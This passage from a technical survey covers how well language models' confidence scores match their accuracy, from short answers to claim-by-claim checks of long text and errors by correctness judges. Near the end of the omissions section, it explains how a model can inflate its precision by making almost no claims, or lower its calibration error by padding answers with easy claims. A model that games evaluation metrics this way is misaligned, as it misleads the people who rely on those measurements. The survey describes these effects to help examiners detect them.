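A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start applying the correction at the first token. Suppose that answers beginning with "Paris" always belong to the Paris group, those beginning with "Rome" never do, and 70% of those beginning with "It's" do. To lower the group's overall share from 0.70 to 0.60, the model must make "Paris" about 14% less likely as a first token, make "Rome" a third more likely, and leave "It's" unchanged. After writing "It's", it must make "Paris" less likely as the next word.

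The right adjustment at each token depends on the probability that the answer will fall in the Paris group, given the text so far. A model can therefore learn the adjustment easily only if it can predict its own distribution of answers before writing them, though it doesn't need to identify the correct one. This prediction is easy for the capital of France but harder for a long calculation, because the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet written.

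This explanation is only partly proved. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model learns every improvement that is easy to learn. They prove that a small addition to the model could compute the correction if it had the necessary predictions, but not that training will find it.

They tested the idea by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each add-on learned to predict its model's distribution of final answers to school mathematics problems from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. The add-ons learned from the models' own answers, so an examiner could predict without reference answers whether a model is calibrated.

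The theory covers only the largest share, because calibrating all the shares at once would involve too many possible corrections for a model to learn. The 0.54 probability that a randomly drawn answer is right depends on every share being calibrated, which the theory does not support. If only the share of 0.70 is calibrated, the probability is between 0.49, if the smaller groups are never right, and 0.55, if Rome is right whenever Paris is wrong.

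### Results from more than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, by reasoning step by step before giving the answer. The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style.

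Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Answering in a word or a sentence made little difference, which fits the theory because answers are grouped regardless of wording. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. A weak model can therefore have calibrated scores if its answers vary enough on the questions it often gets wrong.

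The contrast with the overconfident image classifiers of 2017 may be due to when developers stop training. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves.

These results apply to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect base models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, where a large share of a model's answers to a question may repeat the same myth.

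### Why post-training makes models overconfident

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Training can cause overconfidence even when it rewards each correct answer. Suppose a base model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each is correct that often. If it samples its answers at random, it is right 58% of the time. Always answering A gets more reward, because A is right 70% of the time. If training leads the model to do this, all 50 sampled answers agree, so its confidence is 1.0.

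The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base model, Mistral-7B, with two models built from it. The one trained on example responses with the log loss remained fairly well calibrated. The other was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using a loss that does not reward true probabilities, and was much worse calibrated. The comparison fits the theory but covers only one family of models.

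The GPT-4 diagrams that Kalai and Vempala reprinted show an early example of this loss of calibration. OpenAI attributed it to post-training in *GPT-4*, its announcement of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adds that the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so post-training probably changed the model's confidence rather than reducing its knowledge.

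Calibration on multiple choice also differed greatly between models of that period. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of answers with a similar probability.

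More recent models show the same effect of post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and compared the probabilities of all four options with the outcomes. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised average ECE from 6.2% to 19.3%. Putting the question in the usual chat format, with separate turns for the user and the assistant, raised the ECE further to 22.0%, so most of the increase came from the training itself.

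### Step-by-step reasoning and weak pluralities

Base models that were calibrated when they gave immediate answers to mathematics problems became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. When post-trained models reasoned, they were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems. Nakkiran and colleagues expected reasoning to disturb calibration, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the steps.

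The underconfidence comes from problems where the most common answer is correct but makes up only a modest share of the attempts. Suppose that on each of 100 problems, a model reaches the correct answer in 30 of 50 attempts and gives various wrong answers in the other 20. The most common answer is then correct on all 100 problems, but its confidence is only 0.60, so the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points.

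This is an error only if the score refers to the most common answer. A single answer drawn at random is right 60% of the time in this example, so 0.60 would be a calibrated score for it. A developer who shows users the most common of 50 answers would have to raise the score to 1.0, while a developer who shows one drawn at random could leave it unchanged.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several confidence scores on short factual and science questions and finds only minor differences between ordinary post-trained models and models trained to reason, probably because these questions require little reasoning.

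### Asking a model how sure it is

An examiner can also give the model a question and a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues proposed a confidence score based on this in 2022. The score, usually called P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the token "true". Computing it requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

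A user can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". The reply is itself generated text, so the model may write "90%" because people often write such numbers after an answer, regardless of the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried all three methods on their six models. They asked about each of the four options separately and converted the phrases into numbers, from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

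| Confidence score | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.062 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 |

Post-trained models were worse calibrated with every score. The differences between the rows are harder to interpret, because the probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 1, while a model can state a high percentage for all four options. Only one option in four is right, so a model that states 90% for each has an ECE of 0.65. The high values in the lower rows show that the models often expressed confidence in wrong options they were given, but not how well calibrated their stated percentages would be for the answers they would have chosen. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that post-trained models' stated percentages were better calibrated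 than their token probabilities, and this table does not refute that.

The scores also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's turn to the assistant's, average confidence rose by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. They call this "ownership bias". The answers in the assistant's turn included all four options, so the model would not have chosen most of them itself. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the average ECE for all three scores.

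### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, uses the same groups of sampled answers but measures how widely the answers are spread. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

If the 50 answers split into shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.80. It is zero if all 50 agree and 3.91 if all 50 differ. An examiner can rank questions by entropy and calculate the AUROC to see whether wrong answers tend to come from questions with more varied answers.

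Entropy is not a probability, so checking whether 80% of the answers with an entropy of 0.80 are right would not measure calibration. It also can't be converted into the largest share. When 35 of 50 answers agree, the largest share is 0.70, but the entropy is 0.61 if the other 15 agree with each other and 1.42 if they are all different. To obtain a confidence score from entropy, the examiner would have to use labelled questions to measure how often answers are right at each level of entropy.

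### Commercial models in 2026

Wang and colleagues compared the confidence percentages stated by five commercial models available in spring 2026 with shares of sampled answers. They drew 50 answers to each question and used GPT-5.4 to group them by meaning. The table gives results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions from many fields. "Sampled ECE" is the version calculated by choosing the answer from one half of the sample and measuring its share in the other half.

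| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | Stated ECE | Sampled ECE | HLE: accuracy | Stated ECE | Sampled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.515 | 0.179 | 10% | 0.680 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.203 | 0.345 | 21% | 0.456 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.377 | 0.172 | 15% | 0.792 | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 23% | 0.606 | 0.349 | 7% | 0.732 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.602 | 0.512 | 5% | 0.814 | 0.675 |

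None of the models was well calibrated by either measure. Sampling gave the lower ECE in most cases, but not for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA. On average, about 84% of its answers to a question agreed, but the most common answer was right only 48% of the time. Sampling can only detect errors that vary, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times gets a confidence score of 1.0.

The stated percentages may look somewhat worse calibrated than they were, because Wang and colleagues counted every response without a readable percentage as 100%. The number of usable questions also varied between models, from 1,486 to 2,128 on HLE, so small differences between rows mean little. Overconfident models can also have a higher ECE on harder questions. For example, a model that always gives 100% has an ECE of 0.52 at an accuracy of 48% but 0.95 at 5%.

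Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors on HLE than their predecessors. But high stated confidence in wrong answers remains common. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used a SimpleQA prompt that asks for a best guess and a percentage confidence, and models from different families consistently gave high percentages to wrong answers. When a model said that it did not know or declined to answer, the percentage was almost always near zero, which added little to the answer itself.

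## Measuring calibration claim by claim in long text

A biography written by a language model may contain thirty statements, some right and some wrong. Unlike a short answer, it has no single outcome to compare with a confidence score. The evaluator must therefore divide the text into units, decide what makes a unit correct, and obtain a confidence score and a correctness label for each one before drawing a reliability diagram or calculating the ECE. The choices made at each step can change the result.

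### Response, sentence or claim

A confidence score for a whole response can mean either the expected share of its claims that are true or the probability that all of them are true. Suppose a response makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. A score of 0.9 is then right for the expected share but far too high for the probability that all ten are true, which is about 35%.

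*LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores sentences instead of claims. It trains models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, which is easy for readers to interpret and avoids a separate step to extract claims. But a sentence can be partly right, so its label must either be a fraction or follow a strict rule. *DeepFact* (2026) uses a strict rule that labels a sentence unsupported if any claim in it is unsupported. Under this rule, a sentence with three claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being supported, has only a 73% chance of being labeled supported.

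Atomic claims show where the errors are, but their number depends on who or what extracts them. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) instruct the language model GPT-4o to split a sentence about photosynthesis into four claims: one each for sunlight, carbon dioxide and water being turned into glucose, and one for the production of oxygen. If the sentence had named nitrogen instead of carbon dioxide, a sentence-level check would count one error out of one, while a claim-level check would count one out of four.

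### Extracting claims that stand alone

The judge usually sees one claim at a time, so each must make sense without the surrounding text. Nobody can check "She won it again in 1911" without knowing who "she" is and what she won, so the extractor, usually a language model, rewrites the sentence as "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize again in 1911". Researchers call this step decontextualization. According to *TriQua* (2026), some tools mainly replace pronouns and phrases such as "the company", while others mainly add places and times.

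Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the extractor inserts the wrong person's name, the judge labels a statement that the original model never made. The confidence score and the correctness label may then refer to different statements.

Each extracted claim also needs its own score. The examiner can ask the model about the rewritten claim or use the probabilities of the original tokens. The second method requires knowing which tokens express the claim. Fadeeva and colleagues have GPT-4o find the matching words in the answer, and they exclude claims for which it finds none. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) notes that researchers often have to combine several token-level values into one score per unit and convert the result into a probability before they can test its calibration.

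### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Most current tools derive from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. FActScore uses a language model to list the atomic facts in each sentence of a response, checks them against Wikipedia, and reports the share that are supported, called factual precision. FActScore has no decontextualization step, and *VeriFact* (2025) criticises it for producing many incomplete facts as a result.

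SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of Wei and colleagues (2024), adds this step and extends the method beyond biographies. It extracts the facts, makes them self-contained, and removes those irrelevant to the question. A language model then writes web search queries for each remaining fact and labels the fact as supported or unsupported by the results.

VeriScore, which Song and colleagues introduced in the same year, extracts only verifiable claims. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), it filters out opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements. It uses neighbouring sentences as context when extracting a claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step. It then compares the claim with web search results and labels it supported, contradictory or inconclusive.

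Song and colleagues objected that SAFE's relevance check also discards many verifiable claims. VeriScore has no such check, so a response can gain credit for true statements that do not answer the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, added a relevance filter to VeriScore and used it to evaluate several versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the versions that wrote long answers, the filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more varied instructions. The true effect is probably smaller, because human checkers confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals.

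VeriScore is a common choice in 2026, both for testing models and for labelling their training data, but it is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds it up with a small model that extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore's results correlate strongly with VeriScore's. Another successor, FaStFact, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and reads whole documents as evidence, because short search snippets can be insufficient.

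The labels still depend heavily on how the tool works. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half. Two of the researchers examined 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims. The choice of evidence mattered even more. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the models.

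If checking the claims against different evidence changes the measured precision, the gap between average confidence and precision changes by the same amount. With web search, precision on the longer biographies was mostly about 35%, so confidence scores averaging 0.35 would show no overall gap. With the Wikipedia article as evidence, the same scores for the same claims would look about 20 points too high.

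### True, or supported by the source

A summary that repeats a mistake in its source is faithful to the source but false. For example, an article may say that a company was founded in 1987 when it was founded in 1978.

An examiner can use almost the same procedure to measure faithfulness or factuality. *Listen to the Context* (2025) explains that the main difference is where the judge's evidence comes from. The judge checks a claim against the passages the model received to test faithfulness, and against a wider body of knowledge to test factuality, or at least agreement with that body.

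Fadeeva and colleagues connect the two events with a formula:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

If a source supports 90 of 100 claims that each have a score of 0.9, the scores are calibrated for faithfulness. If 81 of those 90 claims and 4 of the other 10 are true, 85 are true in total, so the scores are five points too high for factuality. With a worse source, if only 60 of the 90 supported claims and the same 4 others are true, the total falls to 64. The scores are then 26 points too high for factuality, although they are still calibrated for faithfulness.

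Fadeeva and colleagues compared ways of finding a model's wrong answers to short factual questions. They gave a small Llama model passages to answer from, and had GPT-4o rewrite half of the passages with plausible mistakes in dates, people, places or events. They measured how well each method worked by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting low-scoring answers works no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it works perfectly.

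| Score | Original passages | Half the passages falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated support from the passages | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Model's probability for the answer without the passages | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The estimate of support could no longer discriminate between true and false answers. Such a score can be calibrated for truth only if it is nearly the same for every answer.

The right event depends on what the reader will do with the text. Someone who wants to know what a contract says needs faithfulness, even if the contract contains a mistake, while someone who wants to know when the company was founded needs factuality. Fadeeva and colleagues object that many benchmarks for answers based on retrieved documents label every unsupported statement a hallucination. Such a benchmark would count the correct date of 1978 as an error.

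### Opinions, vague claims and missing evidence

Some statements, such as opinions, have no outcome to compare with a confidence score. Nobody can establish whether a book is "her finest novel", so a confidence of 0.8 in that statement can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. The examiner should exclude opinions using only the text, before anyone checks the claims. This satisfies Dawid's condition that the choice of cases must not depend on their outcomes.

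Vague claims often receive a label, which makes them harder to handle than claims that can't be labeled. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) gives the example of a biography saying that someone made a significant impact in his field. A judge can find support for that claim about almost anyone with a Wikipedia article. Models also repeat such phrases when they write the same biography several times, so confidence scores based on repeated samples are high. A text full of these phrases can appear well calibrated even if its confidence scores for dates and places are poorly calibrated. The examiner can require each claim to name something specific, but should set that rule before seeing the labels.

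A precise claim can also lack evidence. For example, the date of a minor poet's marriage may be correct but not appear on any page the judge finds. Fadeeva and colleagues label such claims unverifiable and drop them after checking. Tests based on VeriScore often merge "inconclusive" with "contradictory", so an unconfirmed claim counts as wrong.

Either rule can distort the result. Suppose a model gives 100 claims a score of 0.8, and 80 are true. The evidence settles 72 of the 80 true claims but only 10 of the 20 false ones, because few web pages explicitly contradict a false claim such as an invented marriage.

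| Treatment of the 18 unsettled claims | Claims counted | Counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out the truth about each | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Drop them | 82 | 72 | 88% |
| Count them as wrong | 100 | 72 | 72% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they look eight points too low if the examiner drops the unsettled claims, and eight points too high if she counts them as wrong. Dropping them leaves true claims overrepresented, because false claims are more likely to be unsettled.

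The examiner can report a range instead of choosing how to count the unsettled claims. The share of correct claims would be 72% if all 18 unsettled claims were false and 90% if all were true. The true share lies between these limits if the settled labels are correct. A wide range means there is too little evidence to judge calibration.

### When averages hide the errors

Once every claim has a score and a label, the examiner can compare them claim by claim or first average them over each response. The second method can hide large errors. Suppose a response contains ten claims:

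| Confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Average for the response: 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Confidence matches accuracy exactly for the response as a whole, but each claim-level score differs by 0.4 from the accuracy of the claims that received it, so the claim-level ECE is 0.4. A reader who relied on these scores would completely trust the only two wrong claims and doubt five correct ones. The claim-level Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.16 that would result from giving every claim a confidence of 0.8.

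Claim-level scores can also be calibrated when response-level scores are not, because the claim-level calculation pools claims from different responses. Suppose one response has ten claims scored 0.8, all of them right. Another has ten claims scored 0.8, of which six are right, and ten scored 0.4, of which four are right. Over both responses, 16 of the 20 claims scored 0.8 are right, as are 4 of the 10 scored 0.4, so the claim-level ECE is zero. But the first response has an average confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 1.0, while the second has an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.5. The response-level gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.15. A developer deciding which responses to check would miss these gaps if she looked only at the claim-level ECE.

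### The atomic calibration study of 2024

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compared both levels. The researchers tested seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, all now old. The models wrote biographies of 500 people (Bios), answered 1,140 questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and described things from a list of 7,917 that users had mentioned to chatbots (WildHallu). GPT-4o divided the responses into atomic claims and labelled each claim using Wikipedia and Google Search.

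The study compared five confidence scores. The first was the share of 20 further responses that supported the claim. The second was the share of supporting responses among only those that mentioned the claim. If 8 of 20 responses support a claim, 2 contradict it and 10 do not mention it, the first score is 0.4 and the second is 0.8. The other three came from asking the model about the claim: P(True) with the topic as context, P(True) without the topic, and a rating from 0 to 10.

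The table gives the ECE in percent for two of the scores, first at the claim level and then at the response level. For the response-level ECE, the researchers compared each response's average confidence with the share of its claims that were correct.

| Model and score | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, share of samples | 10.0 / 5.6 | 8.5 / 3.0 | 11.1 / 7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, rating | 26.8 / 25.7 | 3.5 / 2.9 | 5.3 / 3.6 |
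| Mistral 7B, share of samples | 13.7 / 8.5 | 8.4 / 2.5 | 12.7 / 10.3 |
| Mistral 7B, rating | 44.5 / 41.4 | 10.0 / 4.4 | 19.7 / 16.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, share of samples | 10.9 / 5.4 | 6.3 / 2.0 | 9.5 / 6.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, rating | 41.5 / 40.7 | 3.5 / 4.4 | 8.2 / 9.1 |

The study concludes that claim-level errors are consistently higher, and its tables mostly support this. Claim-level ECE is higher in 41 of the 45 comparisons, which cover three models, five scores and three datasets. In the exceptions, such as Qwen2's ratings on LongFact, the difference is small.

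The study also found much lower Brier scores for responses than for claims, but this comparison is misleading. A claim is either right or wrong, so a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.16. The share of right claims in a response varies less. If a response has ten independent claims, all scored 0.8, the expected squared error of the response's score is 0.016, a tenth as large, although the calibration is the same.

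A score with a low claim-level ECE was not always useful. On LongFact, Qwen2's ratings had a lower ECE than its share of samples, but their AUROC was only 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the share of samples, which also had the better Brier score. Larger models generally gave better ratings, though not on every dataset. On biographies, the ECE of Qwen2's ratings fell from 41.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version to 11.4% for the 72-billion-parameter version, while the ECE of its share of samples changed little, from 10.9% to 11.2%.

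Within a response, confidence scores obtained by asking the model fell from beginning to end, while those based on samples were lowest in the middle. The researchers suspect that openings and conclusions contain more general statements, which recur from sample to sample.

They checked the extraction and labelling themselves on 30 samples and found an error rate of 6.4%. This is a small check, and Amatya and colleagues later showed how much such labels can vary with the evidence. The pattern across the 45 comparisons is therefore more reliable than any single ECE in the table.

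### What later work has found

Claim-level calibration was still poor in more recent tests. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) labelled claims with VeriScore and compared the labels with the confidence a model stated for each one. Before any special training, the ECE was 0.162 on FactBench, a set of realistic user questions, 0.158 on LongFact and 0.124 on biographies. The AUROC, in the same order, was 0.54, 0.59 and 0.69, so the stated confidence hardly distinguished right claims from wrong ones on FactBench and LongFact.

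After the model was trained to state better confidence scores and make more accurate claims, its ECE on FactBench fell to 0.136 and its AUROC rose to 0.67. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 46% to 66%, but the ECE also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. A model can therefore make fewer errors and still become less well calibrated. These figures can't be compared directly with those of 2024 because the models and labelling tools differed.

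Other work on claims has often measured only discrimination. *IUQ* (2026), which tests several models on biographies and LongFact, reports AUROC, the correlation between confidence and correctness, and a measure similar to AUROC but based on precision and recall. Fadeeva and colleagues also rank their methods by how well each one detects false claims.

### Weighting by claim or by response

Long responses contribute more claims than short ones, so they dominate a pooled ECE. Suppose all claims have a confidence of 0.8. A long response has 40 claims, of which 28 are right, and a short one has 10, all right.

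| Weighting | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim counts equally | 38/50 = 0.76 | +0.04 |
| Every response counts equally | (0.70 + 1.00)/2 = 0.85 | −0.05 |

The same scores look overconfident by one calculation and underconfident by the other. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Weighting by claim measures calibration for a claim drawn at random from everything the model wrote, while weighting by response measures it for a claim drawn at random from a randomly chosen response. Weighting by response suits a developer who cares equally about every user's question. To calculate an ECE this way, the examiner gives each claim a weight of one divided by the number of claims in its response.

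The second method needs a rule for responses with no claims, such as refusals. Amatya and colleagues needed one when they measured precision. One of their trained models usually answered instructions in a word or so, from which VeriScore could extract no claims. The model's average precision was 10% if these responses counted as zero and 78% if they were left out. For calibration, responses without claims have no scores to assess, so the examiner should leave them out and report how many there were.

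Neither weighting reflects how much a claim matters. An error in a drug dose counts the same as an error in the year the drug's manufacturer was founded. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that account for importance. An examiner could also weight claims by importance in an ECE, but someone would have to rate each claim's importance, preferably without knowing which claims were wrong.

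### Why 3,000 claims can be worth 770

Claims from the same response tend to be right or wrong together. If a model confuses two politicians with the same name, it may get the birthplace, party and career wrong in one biography. Thirty claims from one response therefore provide less evidence about the model's calibration than thirty from different responses.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the loss. If there are n claims, m in each response, and the calibration errors of two claims from the same response have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent claims with the same information is

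n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 3,000 claims from 100 responses, the average number of claims per response, m, is 30. If the correlation between claims in the same response is 0.1, the effective sample size is 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 3,000 / 3.9, or about 770. If 80% of the claims are right, the 95% interval for this share is about 1.4 points either way when the claims are treated as independent, but about 2.8 points when the correlation is taken into account.

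Making the responses longer helps little. If each of the 100 responses had 300 claims, the total would rise to 30,000, but they would be equivalent to only about 970 independent claims. With this correlation, 100 responses can never be equivalent to more than 1,000 independent claims, however long they are. Collecting more responses helps more, since 3,000 claims from 1,000 responses of three claims each are equivalent to 2,500 independent claims.

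The formula applies to averages over all claims, such as the signed gap. Each bin of a reliability diagram usually contains only a few claims from any one response, so for the same correlation, less precision is lost there. The examiner can bootstrap by drawing whole responses instead of individual claims, as with scans from the same patient. The atomic calibration study counted every claim as a separate data point. Its large number of responses limits the problem, but its figures for the 500 biographies are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent claims.

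### Omissions and safe claims

Claim-level ECE can't detect omissions because it uses only the claims that the model made. For example, a summary of a drug trial might report the dose, the number of patients and the improvement in their symptoms, but leave out two deaths. The summary would be dangerous even if every claim in it were true, faithful to the source and correctly scored.

SAFE and VeriScore partly address omissions by adding a measure of recall. In the form that Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use for VeriScore, S is the number of supported claims and K is the number expected of a good answer. Recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. The final score, F1, combines recall R with precision P:

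F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With K = 20, a response with 18 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.72. A response whose only claim is supported has perfect precision, but its recall is 0.05 and its F1 is about 0.10.

This recall measures only the number of facts, so a biography of Marie Curie with 20 minor facts and no mention of her Nobel Prizes would get full marks. The result also depends on K, which researchers often set to the typical number of claims in the responses they are comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models, and hence K, could change F1 by more than 0.1 for identical responses. A better test compares the response with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. VeriFact introduced such lists, and Liu and Wang use them to check whether their trained model leaves out more of these facts than the original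 model.

A model can also improve its precision by making very few claims. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the model with the highest precision on biographies, 37%, made an average of only 0.6 claims per biography. Its recall was 2%, compared with 47% for the untrained model. A model can similarly lower its ECE by adding easy claims. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to ten difficult claims and six are correct, which gives an ECE of 0.3. If it adds 30 obvious truths with a confidence of 1.0, its ECE falls to 0.075, although its scores for the difficult claims are no better. Reporting the number of claims per response, the share of refusals and a separate ECE for specific claims helps to reveal these effects.

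A text made up of true claims can still be false. For example, a biography may combine the birthplace of one John Smith with the career of another. Each claim is true of somebody called John Smith, so a judge who sees the claims separately may accept them all. Chiang and Lee designed a variant of FActScore in 2024 for texts with such ambiguous names.

An examiner can compare how well two models assign confidence scores by giving both the same text. In one test, Zhang and colleagues present a fixed response sentence by sentence and ask each model for a score, so neither model can gain by choosing easier claims. However, the test measures confidence in text that someone else may have written, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models can be considerably more confident in answers presented as their own.

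## How wrong correctness labels distort measured calibration

A calibration measurement compares confidence scores with correctness labels, so a wrong label can look like a wrong score. Judges of generated text make many errors, often in the same direction. These errors can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated or hide another model's overconfidence.

### The judges in use

The simplest judge is a program that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Researchers mostly use ROUGE and BLEU, two families of overlap measures developed for summarisation and translation, and count an answer as right if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has six words, one of which matches, so it has a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.29. "It is not Paris" has four words, one of which matches, and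 an F1 of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.3, the program rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found another fault in the standard software. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of words, and the software returns zero if either text has only one word. Most reference answers in common question sets have one or two words, so many right answers count as wrong. BLEU has the same problem with texts of fewer than four words.

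Similarity models convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. They can match texts that are worded differently, but usually still need a threshold. A language model used as a judge takes the question, the reference and the answer, and outputs yes or no.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven judges with human labels on 450 answers, each labelled by four people. Language models, including AlignScore, which is trained to check whether two texts are consistent, agreed best with the human labels. Most overlap and similarity measures did poorly, partly because the best threshold depended on the dataset and on how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen threshold could give almost every answer the same label.

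The choice of judge can greatly change measured calibration. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap program labelled 25.9% of a model's answers to 790 questions as correct, while a small Llama model labelled 54.6% as correct. A model with an average confidence of 0.55 would look almost perfectly calibrated on average with the Llama labels, but 29 points overconfident with the word-overlap labels. Part of the difference comes from the 36.5% of answers that the word-overlap program left as ambiguous, but it labelled only 41% of the remaining answers as correct. The AUROC of an uncertainty score changed much less, from 0.571 to 0.599.

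Language-model judges also disagree with one another. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the wording of a judge's prompt could substantially affect its verdicts, while sampling randomness had less effect. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. In TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the reference answer to "Kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are all types of what?" is "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat". A judge that follows this reference too literally will reject the right answer.

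Human labels are better but not perfect. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained people rated each of 5,364 model responses on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness, and all three agreed 81% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was only 0.28, because most ratings were high, so people would often have agreed by chance. On a subset that more experienced annotators also rated, the original ratings were right 91% of the time on average.

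Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the output, for example by running generated code on test cases or checking whether a text meets a fixed word limit. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend including such tasks in evaluations.

### Choosing a judge can choose the winner

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared methods of estimating a model's uncertainty by their AUROC on sets of questions. They counted how often each method ranked in the top three, once using its average result over several language-model judges and once using only the judge that gave it the best result.

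| Method | Average over judges | Most favourable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity, based on the average log probability of the tokens | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

A researcher who picked the judge after seeing the results could make the lowest token probability look like a leading method in half the tests. Even answer length, which contains no direct information about truth, would rank among the top three methods more than half the time. Researchers should therefore choose the judge before computing any results.

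### A judge with fixed error rates

We can calculate how a judge distorts a reliability diagram from its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a share A of the answers is right, the judge accepts

sensitivity × A + (1 − specificity) × (1 − A).

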